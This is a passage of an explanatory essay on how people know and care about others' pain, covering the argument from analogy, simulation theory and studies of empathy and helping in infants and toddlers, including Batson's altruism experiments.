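The usual objection is that Mill generalises from a single case. Duncan Pritchard calls this reasoning defective because a correlation that someone has found only in himself does not support a conclusion about everybody. Ben may have burnt himself five times, but he has observed the link between burns and pain in only one person. Similarly, someone who found a pearl in the only oyster he had opened would be rash to expect pearls in the others.

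Many philosophers therefore defend the belief as the best explanation of what other people do. Anna screams, snatches her hand away, holds it under the tap and avoids the stove for weeks, and pain explains all of this better than anything else Ben can think of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, some philosophers also propose that testimony is a basic source of this knowledge, so Ben might know that Anna is in pain simply because she tells him.

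### Whether Ben's pain can teach him what Anna's pain is

Before Ben can look for evidence that Anna is in pain, he has to understand what it would be for her to be in pain. Ludwig Wittgenstein saw a difficulty here. In §302 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he says that imagining someone else's pain on the model of one's own is "none too easy a thing to do". Ben has felt only his own pains, and he has to use them to imagine one that he does not feel. He can imagine a pain moving from his hand to his arm, and even on into Anna's arm, but he would still be imagining a pain that he feels, now located in her arm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* describes the extreme case of a solipsist who understands "pain" to mean "my pain" and so cannot conceive of applying the word to anyone else.

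One reply is that Ben can suppose Anna is in the same state he was in when he burnt himself, without having to move the pain anywhere. He already thinks of her as another child, who can see the stove and wants to touch it. Wittgenstein anticipated this reply in §350 and compared it to explaining "five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. That explanation fails because the time of day depends on where the sun is in the sky, and the sun has no place in its own sky. Nothing similar seems to be missing in Anna's case, since she has skin that burns, and she cries and pulls her hand away.

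The reply seems sound, but it relies on Anna's body and behaviour as well as on what Ben once felt. Wittgenstein would have welcomed that. He suggested that children learn to say they are in pain in place of crying. If so, Ben's parents taught him the word "pain" when they saw him cry, and from the beginning it meant something that other people could notice.

P. F. Strawson argues in *Individuals* (1959) that Ben could not understand "I am in pain" before he understood that others can be in pain. To think of a pain as his own, Ben needs the idea of a pain belonging to someone, and Strawson thinks this idea makes sense only if pains could also belong to someone else. Ben must therefore be able to tell other subjects apart. He can do this if they are persons, by which Strawson means beings with both bodies and experiences, but not if they are only invisible minds. Ben doesn't have to observe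 himself to say that he is in pain, and he relies on Anna's behavior to say that she is, but he uses the same concept of pain in both cases.

Strawson's argument is about what it takes to have a concept. A baby can feel pain without thinking of it as his own, and those early pains may still affect how he later expects a burn to feel to someone else.

Max Scheler, in *The Nature of Sympathy* (1913, enlarged in 1923), doubted that people reason by analogy at all. Ben knows his own grimace by how it feels and Anna's by how it looks, so he has no resemblance to reason from until he has matched the two. Heyes's account of how carers imitate infants suggests how he might match them. We also take birds and fish to be suffering, although their movements look little like ours. Scheler thought that we see joy in a laugh and shame in a blush without inferring either. This plausibly describes how it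 feels to watch a face, though a very quick inference might feel the same. Scheler's view does not explain how Ben predicts that Anna will burn herself, because her face shows only interest as she reaches for the stove.

These arguments make it doubtful that Ben could get the concept of Anna's pain from his own pain alone. But his own pain might still help him estimate how much the burn will hurt her.

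### Simulation theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal developed this idea in separate articles in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Gordon traces it to what Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy. Gordon and Heal argued against the "theory theory", which holds that people predict one another from general beliefs about how minds work. On the theory theory, Ben believes that burns hurt people and deduces that this one will hurt Anna. On simulation theory, he can do without that general belief, because he imagines putting his own hand on the stove and uses his reaction to predict hers.

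Alvin Goldman worked out the steps in *Simulating Minds* (2006). Ben starts by imagining Anna's situation. His mind then responds much as it would to the real situation, but he does not act on the response. Finally, he identifies the response and attributes it to Anna. Throughout, he has to leave out anything true of him but not of her, such as knowing that the stove is hot when she does not. Programmers have given some artificial agents a similar method.

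The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who simulate others have to adjust for evident differences between themselves and the other person, such as differences in skill. This is easy if only Anna's situation is different. If she is wearing oven gloves, Ben can imagine wearing them too. It is harder if Anna herself is different. When Ben imagines eating a chilli, he imagines how it would taste to him, so he can't discover that way that Anna likes chillies. He has to learn that from her, and he then relies on a general belief about her, which is what he needs according to the theory theory. The most defensible view is probably a mixture, in which people use themselves as a first model and correct it with what they know about the other person.

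Goldman's last step is also open to Wittgenstein's objection, because Ben has to identify a response as pain and then think of it as Anna's. Gordon tried to avoid the objection by proposing that Ben imagines being Anna, rather than imagining himself in her place and then drawing a conclusion about her. But Ben would still need to know that he had been imagining someone else.

### Babies and blindfolds

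If people use themselves as a model, then giving someone a new experience should change what he expects of others. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tested this on babies. By about their first birthday, babies turn to look where an adult turns, but only if her eyes are open. Yet they also follow an adult wearing a blindfold, as if she could see through it. Meltzoff and Brooks thought this might be because babies often shut their own eyes but have little experience of blindfolds.

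In one experiment, 96 one-year-olds were randomly assigned to three groups. In the first group, an experimenter played a game for about seven minutes in which she repeatedly raised a black cloth between the baby and a toy. The second group played the same game with a cloth that had a window in it, and the third only handled the cloth on a table. The experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two objects, four times in all. Each time, babies gained a point if they looked first at the object she had turned towards and lost a point if they looked first at the other, so scores could range from −4 to 4. The average score was 0.12 for babies who had played with the opaque cloth, 0.69 for those who had played with the windowed cloth, and 0.56 for those who had only handled the cloth.

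By 18 months, children no longer follow a blindfolded adult's gaze. In a second experiment, Meltzoff and Brooks therefore gave some of them a trick cloth that looked opaque on a black table but became transparent when held up to the eyes. They again divided the 72 toddlers into three groups. Those who had looked through the trick cloth had an average gaze-following score of 1.04, compared with 0.12 for those who had looked at an opaque cloth and 0.33 for those who had only handled the trick cloth on the table.

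A score of 1.04 out of 4 is still low, so the toddlers did not follow the adult reliably. But Meltzoff and Brooks assigned the children at random, so they could conclude that the experience caused the difference. They also changed the children's expectations in both directions. The children can't have relied on how the adult looked, because a baby wearing a blindfold sees darkness and never sees his own covered face.

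It is less clear what the children learned. They may have learned that the adult could not see, or only that nobody can see through this particular cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks favour a third possibility, that the children learned how a viewer, a barrier and an object must be arranged for the viewer to see the object. The children could apply this to themselves and to others without thinking about what the adult was experiencing.

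In a later experiment, 18-month-olds who had worn an opaque blindfold seemed to expect a blindfolded actor to miss the removal of an object and to act on her false belief about where it was, but those who had worn a trick blindfold did not. This suggests that the children were thinking about what the actor saw and believed. However, the evidence came from where they looked as they anticipated the actor's next move. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues note in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* that several teams failed to replicate a well-known experiment of this type.

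These experiments show that first-hand experience can change what children expect of others, but not that children need it to form those expectations. Meltzoff and Brooks think babies might learn just as well by watching a blindfolded adult fumble for things. Seeing is also simpler than pain in one respect, because the adult either sees the object or does not, while a burn can hurt a little or a lot.

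### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, so they can't use their own pain as a model for someone else's. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes one such man, Paul, who estimates that he has had hundreds of broken bones. He finds it hard to show empathy for people in pain because he has never felt any. This fits Locke's view that people can know pain only by experiencing it.

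Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people with this condition to people with normal sensitivity in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). When the researchers described painful situations, the patients rated the pain no differently from the other group. They were also about as ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they rated the pain lower and less consistently, and they found the clips less upsetting.

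So the patients could learn from other people which injuries hurt, and they could recognise pain in a face, as Scheler might have expected. They had difficulty when they saw the injury but no reaction. Simulation should be most useful in this situation, which is much like Ben's at the stove, since Anna has not yet reacted. Some patients managed better than others. Patients with more emotional empathy in general tended to see more pain, but the researchers found no such relationship in the comparison group.

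Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that both groups showed activity in the insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex. The team took this as evidence that such activity can occur without observers re-enacting their own pain. People with more activity in these areas also showed more physical arousal in the comparison group, but not among the patients. The patients' empathy scores instead correlated with activity in regions that people use to take another's perspective. This suggests that the patients relied on a different process to understand others' pain, though 13 people is a small group for a correlation.

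The patients don't refute Locke, because they had presumably known grief, fear and rejection, and Jarrett suggests that they may have drawn on those experiences. If so, they knew from experience what unpleasantness is like, even though they had never felt the sensation of a burn.

Most people are sometimes in a similar position. Marco Loggia, commenting on the scans in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, asked how human beings empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. People with an ordinary sense of pain can also misjudge how much pain someone else is in. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* cites a comparison of nurses' ratings with those of patients with heart disease. The nurses were right 60 per cent of the time, but underestimated the pain in 27.6 per cent of cases and overestimated it in 12.4 per cent.

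### Broccoli and crackers

People's tastes in food vary much more than their reactions to burns. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months to find out when children begin to take differences in taste into account.

Repacholi and Gopnik had 14-month-olds and 18-month-olds taste crackers and raw broccoli, expecting nearly all of them to prefer the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. For half the children, she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and for the rest she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some, so the children had to work out which food she wanted from her earlier reactions. The 14-month-olds offered the food they preferred, while the 18-month-olds offered the one she had liked, even when it was broccoli.

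Children seem to stop treating their own tastes as everybody's at this point, but some psychologists doubt that the older children understood that the woman wanted the broccoli and they did not. According to Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007), these sceptics think that children under four understand which things are desirable but not that the same thing can be desirable to one person and undesirable to another. A toddler could pass the test by learning that broccoli is the right thing to give this woman, and he gives up nothing he wants by letting her have it.

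It is harder for a child to attribute to someone a desire that is incompatible with another person's. Fizke and colleagues (2014) gave children belief and desire tasks of equal complexity and found, as they had expected, that performance on both was related to executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a first response. If Ben and Anna both want the only swing, Ben may have to suppress the thought that he should have it before he can consider what Anna wants.

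Preschool children can also learn people's tastes from their choices. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) describes evidence that they notice when someone's selection is unlikely to be random. If Anna takes five raisins from a bag that is nearly all nuts, Ben can infer that she likes raisins. He could infer very little if the bag held only raisins.

Adults can correct for differences in pain as well as in taste. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) describe an experiment in which people saw things that would have hurt them but that they knew didn't hurt the other person, such as surgery on an anaesthetised part of the body. The viewers' brains responded in areas involved in distinguishing oneself from others and in evaluating emotions. This fits the idea that people first react as if the event were happening to them and then correct the reaction, though a brain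 scan of this kind can't show that the steps happen in that order.

### Starting from oneself and adjusting

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people estimate someone else's view by starting with their own and adjusting it step by step until the estimate seems plausible. On this account, people tend to stop too soon because the first plausible estimate is usually still close to their own view. In behavioural experiments that supported the proposal, participants took longer to say that another person would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. They were more egocentric when they had to hurry and less so when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

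Starting from oneself is not necessarily a mistake, though. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) asked 31 hungry people to bid for snacks, which revealed their own tastes. The participants then tried to learn which snack a stranger had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They saw every pair 30 times and earned a penny for each correct guess. After each guess, the screen showed an answer that was right 80 per cent of the time.

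The researchers treated each participant's own taste as a Bayesian prior, which is a probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence and then revises as evidence comes in. The probability that the stranger prefers a particular snack starts at:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔv))

Here Δv is how much more the participant bid for that snack than for the alternative, and β is how heavily she relies on her own taste. If β is 0, her own taste makes no difference, and P is 0.5.

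Suppose that Ben, now grown up, would pay 70p more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits, and that β is 2 for each pound of difference. Then βΔv is 1.4, and before he has seen any evidence, the probability he gives to Anna's preferring the Twix is about 0.80. The screen now indicates that she chose the Polo Fruits. It would do this 80 per cent of the time if she prefers them and 20 per cent of the time if she prefers the Twix, so his new probability is

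(0.80 × 0.2) / (0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8) = 0.50

The table shows what happens if the screen keeps indicating Polo Fruits, for Ben and for someone who starts with no opinion.

| Reports of Polo Fruits | Ben's probability for the Twix | Neutral guesser's probability for the Twix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Relying on his own taste keeps Ben one report behind throughout. If Anna had liked the Twix, it would have put him one report ahead. A stronger prior takes more reports to overcome. If Ben had started at 0.99, he would still give the Twix a probability of about 0.61 after three reports and would change his mind only after the fourth.

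By this arithmetic, Ben's own taste should hardly matter after 30 rounds. But in the last ten rounds, when the participants had stopped improving, they still made more mistakes about tastes that differed from their own. Tarantola and colleagues therefore added another influence to their model. They assumed that noisy evidence builds up during each decision until it reaches the threshold for one answer, and that the process starts closer to the threshold for the snack the participant likes. The version with both influences predicted the results best.

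Another 30 people did the same task without knowing the answers were somebody's choices, and their own tastes affected their guesses in a similar way. Some of what looks like projection may therefore be a general tendency to pick what we like. Those who knew they were learning about a person did better on their first guesses, apparently because they considered which snacks were popular. Likewise, if Ben prefers Polo Fruits but knows that most people would rather have a Twix, he should guess that Anna would too.

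Tarantola and colleagues also used simulations to test whether the bias helps. Simulated learners with the best-performing prior beat those with a neutral prior by 7.2 percentage points on the first guess, but this advantage almost vanished as evidence accumulated. When the researchers generated tastes at random, so that one person's tastes did not predict another's, relying on one's own taste made performance worse. Using oneself as a starting point is therefore reasonable where people's tastes tend to agree. The problem, according to Epley and colleagues, is that people adjust too little when tastes differ.

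### Whether others come first

All of this assumes that a child starts from his own point of view. *Vicarious representation* traces this assumption back at least to Piaget, and most developmental psychologists have shared it. Victoria Southgate proposed the opposite in *Are Infants Altercentric?* (2020). She suggests that young infants readily register what other people are attending to but do not yet represent themselves, so they store the other person's view of a scene instead of their own. This could help them learn, because adults tend to look at things worth knowing about.

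The proposal predicts, oddly, that a baby who sees a toy in one place with an adult, and then in another place alone, will remember it as being where they saw it together. *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* (2023) sets out this prediction. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) reports this kind of bias in babies at 8 months but not at 12 months. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) reports the error at 9 months and correct memory by 18 months.

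Other people's views still have some influence after that. In *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, 14-month-olds searched a box for longer when another person believed it still held something than when the person did not, even though the children's own knowledge was the same in both cases. The researchers could not tell whether the children were attributing a belief to the other person or had simply absorbed it.

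The 14-month-olds who handed over crackers seem to show the reverse, since they relied on their own tastes. But the results may be compatible, because Southgate's evidence concerns where things are. A baby can see where his mother is looking and remember a toy's location accordingly, without judging whether she would enjoy playing with it. He can't taste what she tastes. If Southgate is right, an infant's first task is to find out which point of view is his own. Scheler suggested something similar when he wrote that a child's experiences at first belong neither to himself nor to anyone else. The argument from analogy would then be a poor account of how children first come to know about other people, even if a four-year-old like Ben later uses his own burn to predict Anna's.

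### The golden rule and other people's tastes

Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts the golden rule with extending to strangers the concern one already has for one's family. The rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you, so it works best where people like the same things. George Bernard Shaw advised against following it in *Man and Superman* (1903) because "Their tastes may not be the same." Repacholi and Gopnik note that toddlers tend to comfort other people in ways that they would find comforting themselves, for example by offering their own favourite toy. This is kind, but a toy may not help a mother who has a headache.

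Applying the rule literally is like starting with a prior of 1 that other people share your tastes. If Ben were certain that Anna liked whatever he liked, no number of reports about Polo Fruits could change his mind.

Defenders of the rule can reply that Ben would want other people to consider his tastes, so he should consider theirs. On this reading, if Ben likes a hug when he is upset but Anna prefers to be left alone, he should leave her alone when she is upset. That answers Shaw, but Ben can follow the rule only if he already knows what Anna prefers, and the rule does not help him find out.

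## How concern for others appears in children, and whether it is for the other's sake

Knowing that Anna prefers to be left alone when she is upset will help Ben comfort her only if he wants her to feel better. Martin Hoffman, who described five ways people come to share another's distress, thought that such concern grows out of this shared distress, in stages that depend on how clearly a child distinguishes himself from other people.

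### Hoffman's stages

The first stage is global distress, as when a newborn cries on hearing another baby cry. Hoffman thinks such a baby has no clear idea of where it ends and other people begin, so it can't tell who is in distress. Towards the end of the first year, the distress becomes egocentric. Hoffman describes an eleven-month-old girl who saw another child fall and cry. She looked about to cry herself, then put her thumb in her mouth and buried her face in her mother's lap, as she did when she was hurt.

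Early in the second year, a child can tell that someone else is upset but assumes that whatever comforts him will comfort anyone. Hoffman calls this stage quasi-egocentric. One 14-month-old boy took a crying friend by the hand and led him to his own mother, although the friend's mother was there too. Later in the second year, children begin to respond to what the other person actually feels and needs. Macmillan's *Helping, Comforting, and Learning from Others in Childhood* retells Hoffman's story of David, aged two, who offered a crying friend his own teddy bear. When that didn't work, he fetched the friend's bear from the next room, and the friend hugged it. David may have found the right bear by trial and error, but he kept trying until his friend had what he needed.

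The girl with her thumb in her mouth was looking after herself, whereas David was looking after his friend. According to Hoffman, a child at first has an unpleasant feeling and a wish for it to end, neither of which belongs to anyone in particular. As he comes to distinguish himself from his friend, he also separates his own distress from his friend's. He still wants his own to end, but now he also has a wish for his friend's to end, which is concern.

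It is not obvious why the wish should divide in this way. Ben has to distinguish Anna from himself before he can want anything for her sake, but making that distinction doesn't ensure that he will. He could equally be relieved to discover that the pain is hers and not his. Hoffman accepts that the change does not always happen. *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood* describes what Hoffman calls "egoistic drift", in which a child becomes so upset that his attention shifts from the victim to himself.

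### Lipstick and mirrors

If Hoffman is right, concern should appear at about the time children form an explicit idea of themselves. Psychologists usually test for this idea by having a mother secretly put a dot of lipstick on her child's nose. They then show the child a mirror, and he passes if he touches his own nose.

Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues used this test in *Development of concern for others* (1992). They collected reports of what children did at home and observed them during visits at 18, 21 and 24 months, when strangers pretended to be in pain. Between their first and second birthdays, the children began to help, share and offer comfort, and they did so more often and in more ways as they grew older. They also tried more often to put things right after upsetting somebody. Self-recognition developed over the same period.

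Doris Bischof-Köhler found a closer connection between self-recognition and compassion. She gave 126 children the mirror test and watched how they responded to a playmate in distress. Almost all the children who recognised themselves showed compassion and tried to help, while the others looked perplexed or remained indifferent. She got a similar result with another 36 children, aged 14 to 22 months.

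Older toddlers are better at both recognising themselves and comforting people, so it helps to compare children of the same age. *Cognitive and Social Influences on Early Prosocial Behavior in Two Sociocultural Contexts* reports that 19-month-olds who recognised themselves were more helpful in Berlin (38 children) but not in Delhi (39 children). *When do children begin to care for others?* (Paulus, Becher and colleagues, 2024) covers 73 children aged 18 months with results from a mirror self-recognition test, which 45 per cent passed. Children who passed showed slightly more concern for their mothers (a coefficient of 0.09) but not for an experimenter (−0.04). Even the result for mothers is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that self-recognition could not reduce concern.

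These results make it unlikely that children must pass the mirror test before they can feel concern for others. A child could know that Anna's pain is not his own before he can recognize his own reflection.

### Concern in the first year

Davidov and her colleagues argue that to feel concern for others, a baby needs only an implicit sense of the difference between himself and other people, such as newborns show when they react differently to their own cries and another baby's. They visited 165 Israeli infants at 3 months, and most of them again at 6, 12 and 18 months. The mother pretended to hurt her finger and the experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, each for a minute. The infants also watched a video of a crying baby. For comparison, they watched a video of a babbling baby and listened to their mothers read from a school science textbook.

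Coders rated concern from 0 to 3, looking for signs such as a sad or furrowed face directed at the victim. At 3 months, the average was 0.64 when someone was in distress and 0.25 otherwise. At 6 months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. Dividing each difference by how much it varied between infants gives effect sizes of roughly 1.0 and 1.8, which are very large for psychology. When someone was in distress, the infants' own distress was low (0.23 at 3 months) and no higher than in the neutral scenes. Hoffman's theory predicts the opposite pattern for this age. Davidov's team also had a coder rate some of the 6-month-olds without hearing the sound or knowing what the infants were watching, and this coder also saw much more concern when somebody was in distress.

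Faint expressions can still produce a large effect of this kind, and 39 per cent of the 3-month-olds averaged 0.5 or less. Surprisingly, 69 per cent of them smiled at least once while someone was in distress. Davidov's team do not think these babies were callous, because those who smiled showed no less concern than the others, and many seemed to be trying to engage the victim.

Infants who showed more concern at 6 months were more likely to help at 18 months, when 41 per cent of the toddlers tried to help or comfort the mother or experimenter. Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of helping by 2.9, but few infants were a whole point apart, so the difference between typical infants was smaller. An infant whose concern was one standard deviation (0.41 points) above average would have about a 52 per cent chance of helping, compared with 41 per cent for an infant with average concern.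 The infants' own distress did not predict helping.

Paulus and colleagues doubt that such faint expressions show concern. A furrowed brow can also show surprise, which a mother reading a textbook is unlikely to cause. They therefore used Davidov's scoring scheme but compared infants' responses to an experimenter who pretended to be in pain with their responses to one who laughed loudly for a minute. They tested 127 infants at 6 months, about half of them at 10 months, most of the others at 14 months, and 97 at 18 months. The table gives their estimated averages, which I calculated from the starting scores and the changes between ages.

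| Age | Concern when she cried | Concern when she laughed | Infant's own distress when she cried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 months | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 14 months | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 18 months | 1.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The difference between crying and laughing at 6 months is statistically significant, but Paulus and colleagues consider it too small to count as concern. They note that 6-month-olds who scored higher on concern tended to be more distressed themselves. Infants who showed more concern for their mothers did not reliably show more for the experimenter until 18 months, whereas Davidov found some consistency from 3 months. The infants' own distress rose and then fell as concern increased, much as Hoffman would expect.

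The two teams found similar levels of concern towards the experimenter at 18 months, with averages of 1.33 in Davidov's study and 1.22 in that of Paulus and colleagues. At 6 months, however, the averages were 1.13 and 0.32. Babies in Israel and Germany are unlikely to differ that much. The coders may have disagreed about how faint an expression to count as concern, or the German infants may have responded less because the experimenter hurt herself about two metres away. It will be hard to say how much concern a 6-month-old shows until the same coders rate both sets of videos. But both sets of results fit a gradual increase better than a sudden change in the second year.

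Attempts to comfort someone are harder to mistake for surprise. In *Early empathy development* (2025), Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues studied 44 infants in rural Uganda and 49 in and around York. An adult pretended to be injured and either showed distress or stayed calm. By 9 months, infants in both places showed concerned expressions and some had begun to offer comfort. Comforting became more common by 18 months. In an earlier study of 37 infants, *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011), helping was rare in the first year, although the infants already showed modest concern. A baby who can't yet walk has few ways of helping anyone, so he may well feel concern before he can act on it.

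### Helping, and liking those who help

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 18-month-olds readily help strangers with small practical problems. In one of their tasks, an experimenter hanging up cloths dropped a peg and reached for it without success. In the control version, he threw the peg down on purpose. Of the 24 toddlers, 22 helped at least once, and in six of the ten tasks they helped more when he had a problem than when he did not. They usually acted within ten seconds, before he looked at them or asked for help, and he did not reward or thank them. Warneken and Tomasello later found that 20-month-olds who received a material reward for helping were less likely to help afterwards than those who received nothing.

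These toddlers don't seem to have helped to get something. But they may have enjoyed joining in, or wanted to see the job finished, without caring about the man who had dropped the peg. Helping someone in pain is a better sign of concern, and it is less common at this age. In Davidov's study, 37 per cent of 18-month-olds tried to help or comfort their mothers, but only 10 per cent did so for the experimenter. Toddlers may help less often with a sore knee than with a dropped peg partly because they are less sure what to do about it. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2013) cite evidence that two-year-olds will share things even when they lose something by doing so, which is harder to explain by enjoyment of the activity.

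A well-known 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to show that babies care how people treat each other long before they can help. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many later studies also found a preference for helpers, though usually a weaker one.

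ManyBabies 4, a replication that Kelsey Lucca led with Hamlin and many other researchers, did not find that infants preferred the helper. Thirty-seven laboratories tested more than 1,000 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and the analysis included 567 of them. In the version with a climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a version where the characters pushed an object that was not trying to climb, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. The infants watched videos instead of a live puppet show, so a preference might still appear under the original conditions. But a preference that depends so much on the presentation would be poor evidence that babies generally approve of helping.

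Babies may favour victims more reliably. Neuroscience News' *Babies display empathy for victims as early as 6 months* describes an experiment in which more than 80 per cent of infants aged five to nine months chose a figure that had shown distress after another figure bullied it. They had no preference when they saw the same figures without the story. Given the results of ManyBabies 4, a large replication of this experiment would be useful too. Even if the result holds, it wouldn't show that the babies wanted things to go well for the victim, because they could have chosen it only because the bully frightened them.

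### What parents add

Suppose Ben pulls Anna's hair and she cries. His father could shout at him, or he could say, "Look, she's crying because you hurt her." Hoffman calls the second method induction. Ben already shares some of Anna's distress when she cries, and his father directs his attention to her and tells him that he caused it. Hoffman thinks that the shared distress then becomes guilt, which Ben can relieve by comforting Anna or apologising. After many such occasions, the thought of pulling her hair may be enough to make him feel guilty. His father has to be firm enough for Ben to listen, but if he frightens Ben too much, Ben will worry about himself and not about Anna.

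In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that children in early adolescence were more empathic and more helpful if their parents used more induction, and that differences in empathy accounted for the link between induction and helpfulness. The parents may not have caused the difference, since it is easier to reason with a child who already cares. Mothers may also influence concern before their children can follow an explanation. Paulus and colleagues rated how well mothers noticed and responded to their infants' signals at 6 months. Infants with more responsive mothers showed a larger increase in concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months. The study did not find this link at other ages or for infants' concern for their mothers.

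Concern for someone in pain doesn't stop toddlers from hurting people. Audun Dahl has observed that in their second year they often hit, bite or pull hair without provocation, and without seeming upset themselves. He argues that children are not born with an aversion to harming others but acquire it gradually, from seeing how their victims react and from their parents, who object to hitting more consistently than to many other things. By about the age of three, children begin to judge that hitting is wrong, and not only because an adult has forbidden it. On this account, besides wanting Anna to stop crying, Ben has to connect her crying with what he did and come to think that he should not have done it.

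### Elaine's electric shocks

A child who comforts Anna may just want her to stop screaming. Daniel Batson, an American social psychologist, spent decades testing whether people ever help for the other person's sake. In his essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he hypothesizes that concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare. An ultimate goal is one a person wants for itself. If Ben wants Anna to feel better only so that he can feel better, her welfare is a means and not his ultimate goal.

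Batson's best-known test relies on the fact that leaving relieves personal distress but does nothing for the victim. In 1981 he and his colleagues had 44 women watch a student called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks while she performed a memory task. They had in fact recorded her performance in advance. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant read a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either like her own or quite different. The researchers expected similarity to produce more concern.
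2. Half the participants learned that they would watch only the first two trials, so they could soon leave. The rest expected to watch all ten.
3. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made shocks especially unpleasant for her.
4. The experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

The chance to leave should have reduced helping if the participants wanted only to relieve their own distress, but made little difference if they wanted Elaine to stop suffering.

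| | Could leave after two trials | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% helped | 82% helped |

Most of the women who thought Elaine was different from them left if they could, while most of those who thought she was similar offered to take the shocks even when they were free to go. Each group had only 11 women, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person. But Miho Toi and Batson found a similar pattern in 1982, when they asked students to help a classmate who had missed lectures after a car accident. Among students who had listened to her story without trying to imagine her feelings, 33 per cent helped if they could easily avoid her afterwards and 76 per cent if they would see her in class. Among those who had imagined her feelings, 71 and 81 per cent helped.

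The women who felt concern may have stayed because they knew they would still remember Elaine after leaving, and would feel guilty. Batson's group therefore gave some people a good excuse not to help, for example by telling them that most others had refused. This reduced helping among people who felt little concern, but hardly affected those who felt more. People might also help because they look forward to the pleasure of having helped, in which case they should be disappointed when somebody else solves the problem first. Batson's group found that people who felt concern were about as pleased when the victim's suffering ended without their help as when they had helped.

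Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) used similar reasoning with two-year-olds. The children saw an adult who needed help, and the researchers measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils narrowed about as much when another person helped as when the child did, and stayed wider when nobody helped. So the children don't seem to have wanted the credit, but they might have been bothered by the unfinished task rather than by the adult's problem. *How developing prosocial motivations shape children's altruism* (Hepach and Daniel, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic motives for helping from extrinsic and strategic ones. A dislike of unfinished tasks would be an intrinsic motive, but it wouldn't be concern for the adult.

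Robert Cialdini proposed that concern for a victim makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to improve it. Participants who felt concern helped less if they had been told this. Batson's group replied with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Among participants who felt concern, those expecting the film helped as much as those who were not. The results conflict, but the placebo may have reduced helping in another way, such as by distracting people from the victim.

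In 1997 Cialdini and his colleagues asked people how they would respond if a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative were in need. They also asked how far the participants felt "one" with that person, partly by having them choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Once the researchers took this feeling of oneness into account, concern no longer predicted how much help people said they would give. Cialdini concluded that when people help those they are close to, they are partly helping themselves. His conclusion is almost the reverse of Hoffman's theory, in which children begin to feel concern when they stop confusing themselves with others.

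Batson's group objected that Cialdini's participants had only imagined helping. They gave students a real chance to help Katie Banks, who was supposedly bringing up her younger brother and sister after their parents had died. Some students learned that she attended their university, and others that she attended a rival one. Students who imagined her feelings felt more concern and helped more whichever university she attended, and measures of merging did not explain the difference. The idea of merging also has a conceptual problem. If Ben really took Anna's hand for his own, he would put the wrong hand under the tap. If he merely feels close to her, that may explain why he cares about her, but it doesn't make his motive selfish.

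Each of these experiments removes one selfish motive but not others, so a sceptic can always suggest that a different one explains the result. Still, the sceptic needs a new motive for almost every experiment, while Batson can explain most of the results with one. The experiments make it likely that some people sometimes help for another's sake, but they do not show that this motive is especially strong or fair. Concern for one person can lead people to treat others unfairly, and in 1983 Batson's group found that even people who felt mainly concern tended to leave if they expected the shocks to be clearly painful.

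### Knowing without caring

Batson thinks that people feel concern when they see that someone is in need and value that person's welfare. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, people who value someone's welfare can feel concern even when they do not share that person's feelings, for instance by imagining the situation of someone who is absent.

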